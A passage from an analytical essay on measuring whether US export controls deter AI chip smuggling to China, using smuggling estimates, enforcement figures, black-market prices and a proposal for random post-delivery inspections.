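A company that considers diverting chips and decides against it leaves no record. Smuggling can also increase because demand rises, even if the threat works as well as before. Suppose the threat stops half of all planned smuggling. If planned smuggling rises from 200,000 chips a year to 400,000, the number smuggled doubles from 100,000 to 200,000.

The restriction on the H20 may have increased smuggling in 2025, since it gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers switched to more powerful models.

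Enforcement figures are just as hard to interpret. Indictments from BIS investigations rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, which could mean more crime, better detection or both. Torres Trade Law quotes Kessler as saying that businesses used to see export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this has "changed dramatically". BIS is punishing companies more heavily, but that doesn't show that they are breaking fewer rules.

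Companies delayed or cancelled cloud deals after the November rule, according to SemiAnalysis, and this is better evidence of a change in behaviour. But the rule changed what was legal as well as the penalties for violators. Some companies probably cancelled because they obey the law, whatever the penalty.

Black-market prices could be another clue, since smugglers who fear punishment should charge more. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, which suggests that sellers saw little risk. The higher markups reported by Epoch AI could reflect greater risk or a shortage of chips. Researchers could compare prices before and after the Super Micro charges in March 2026, but they would have to account for changes in legal supply.

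Random inspections would be more informative. If BIS picked 300 deliveries of AI servers at random and reliably confirmed that every server was still in place, it could be about 95 per cent confident that buyers had diverted no more than 1 per cent of deliveries. BIS made about six times that many post-delivery checks in fiscal year 2025. Repeating the inspections each year would show whether diversion was falling, though BIS would still have to work out how much of the change was due to its penalties.
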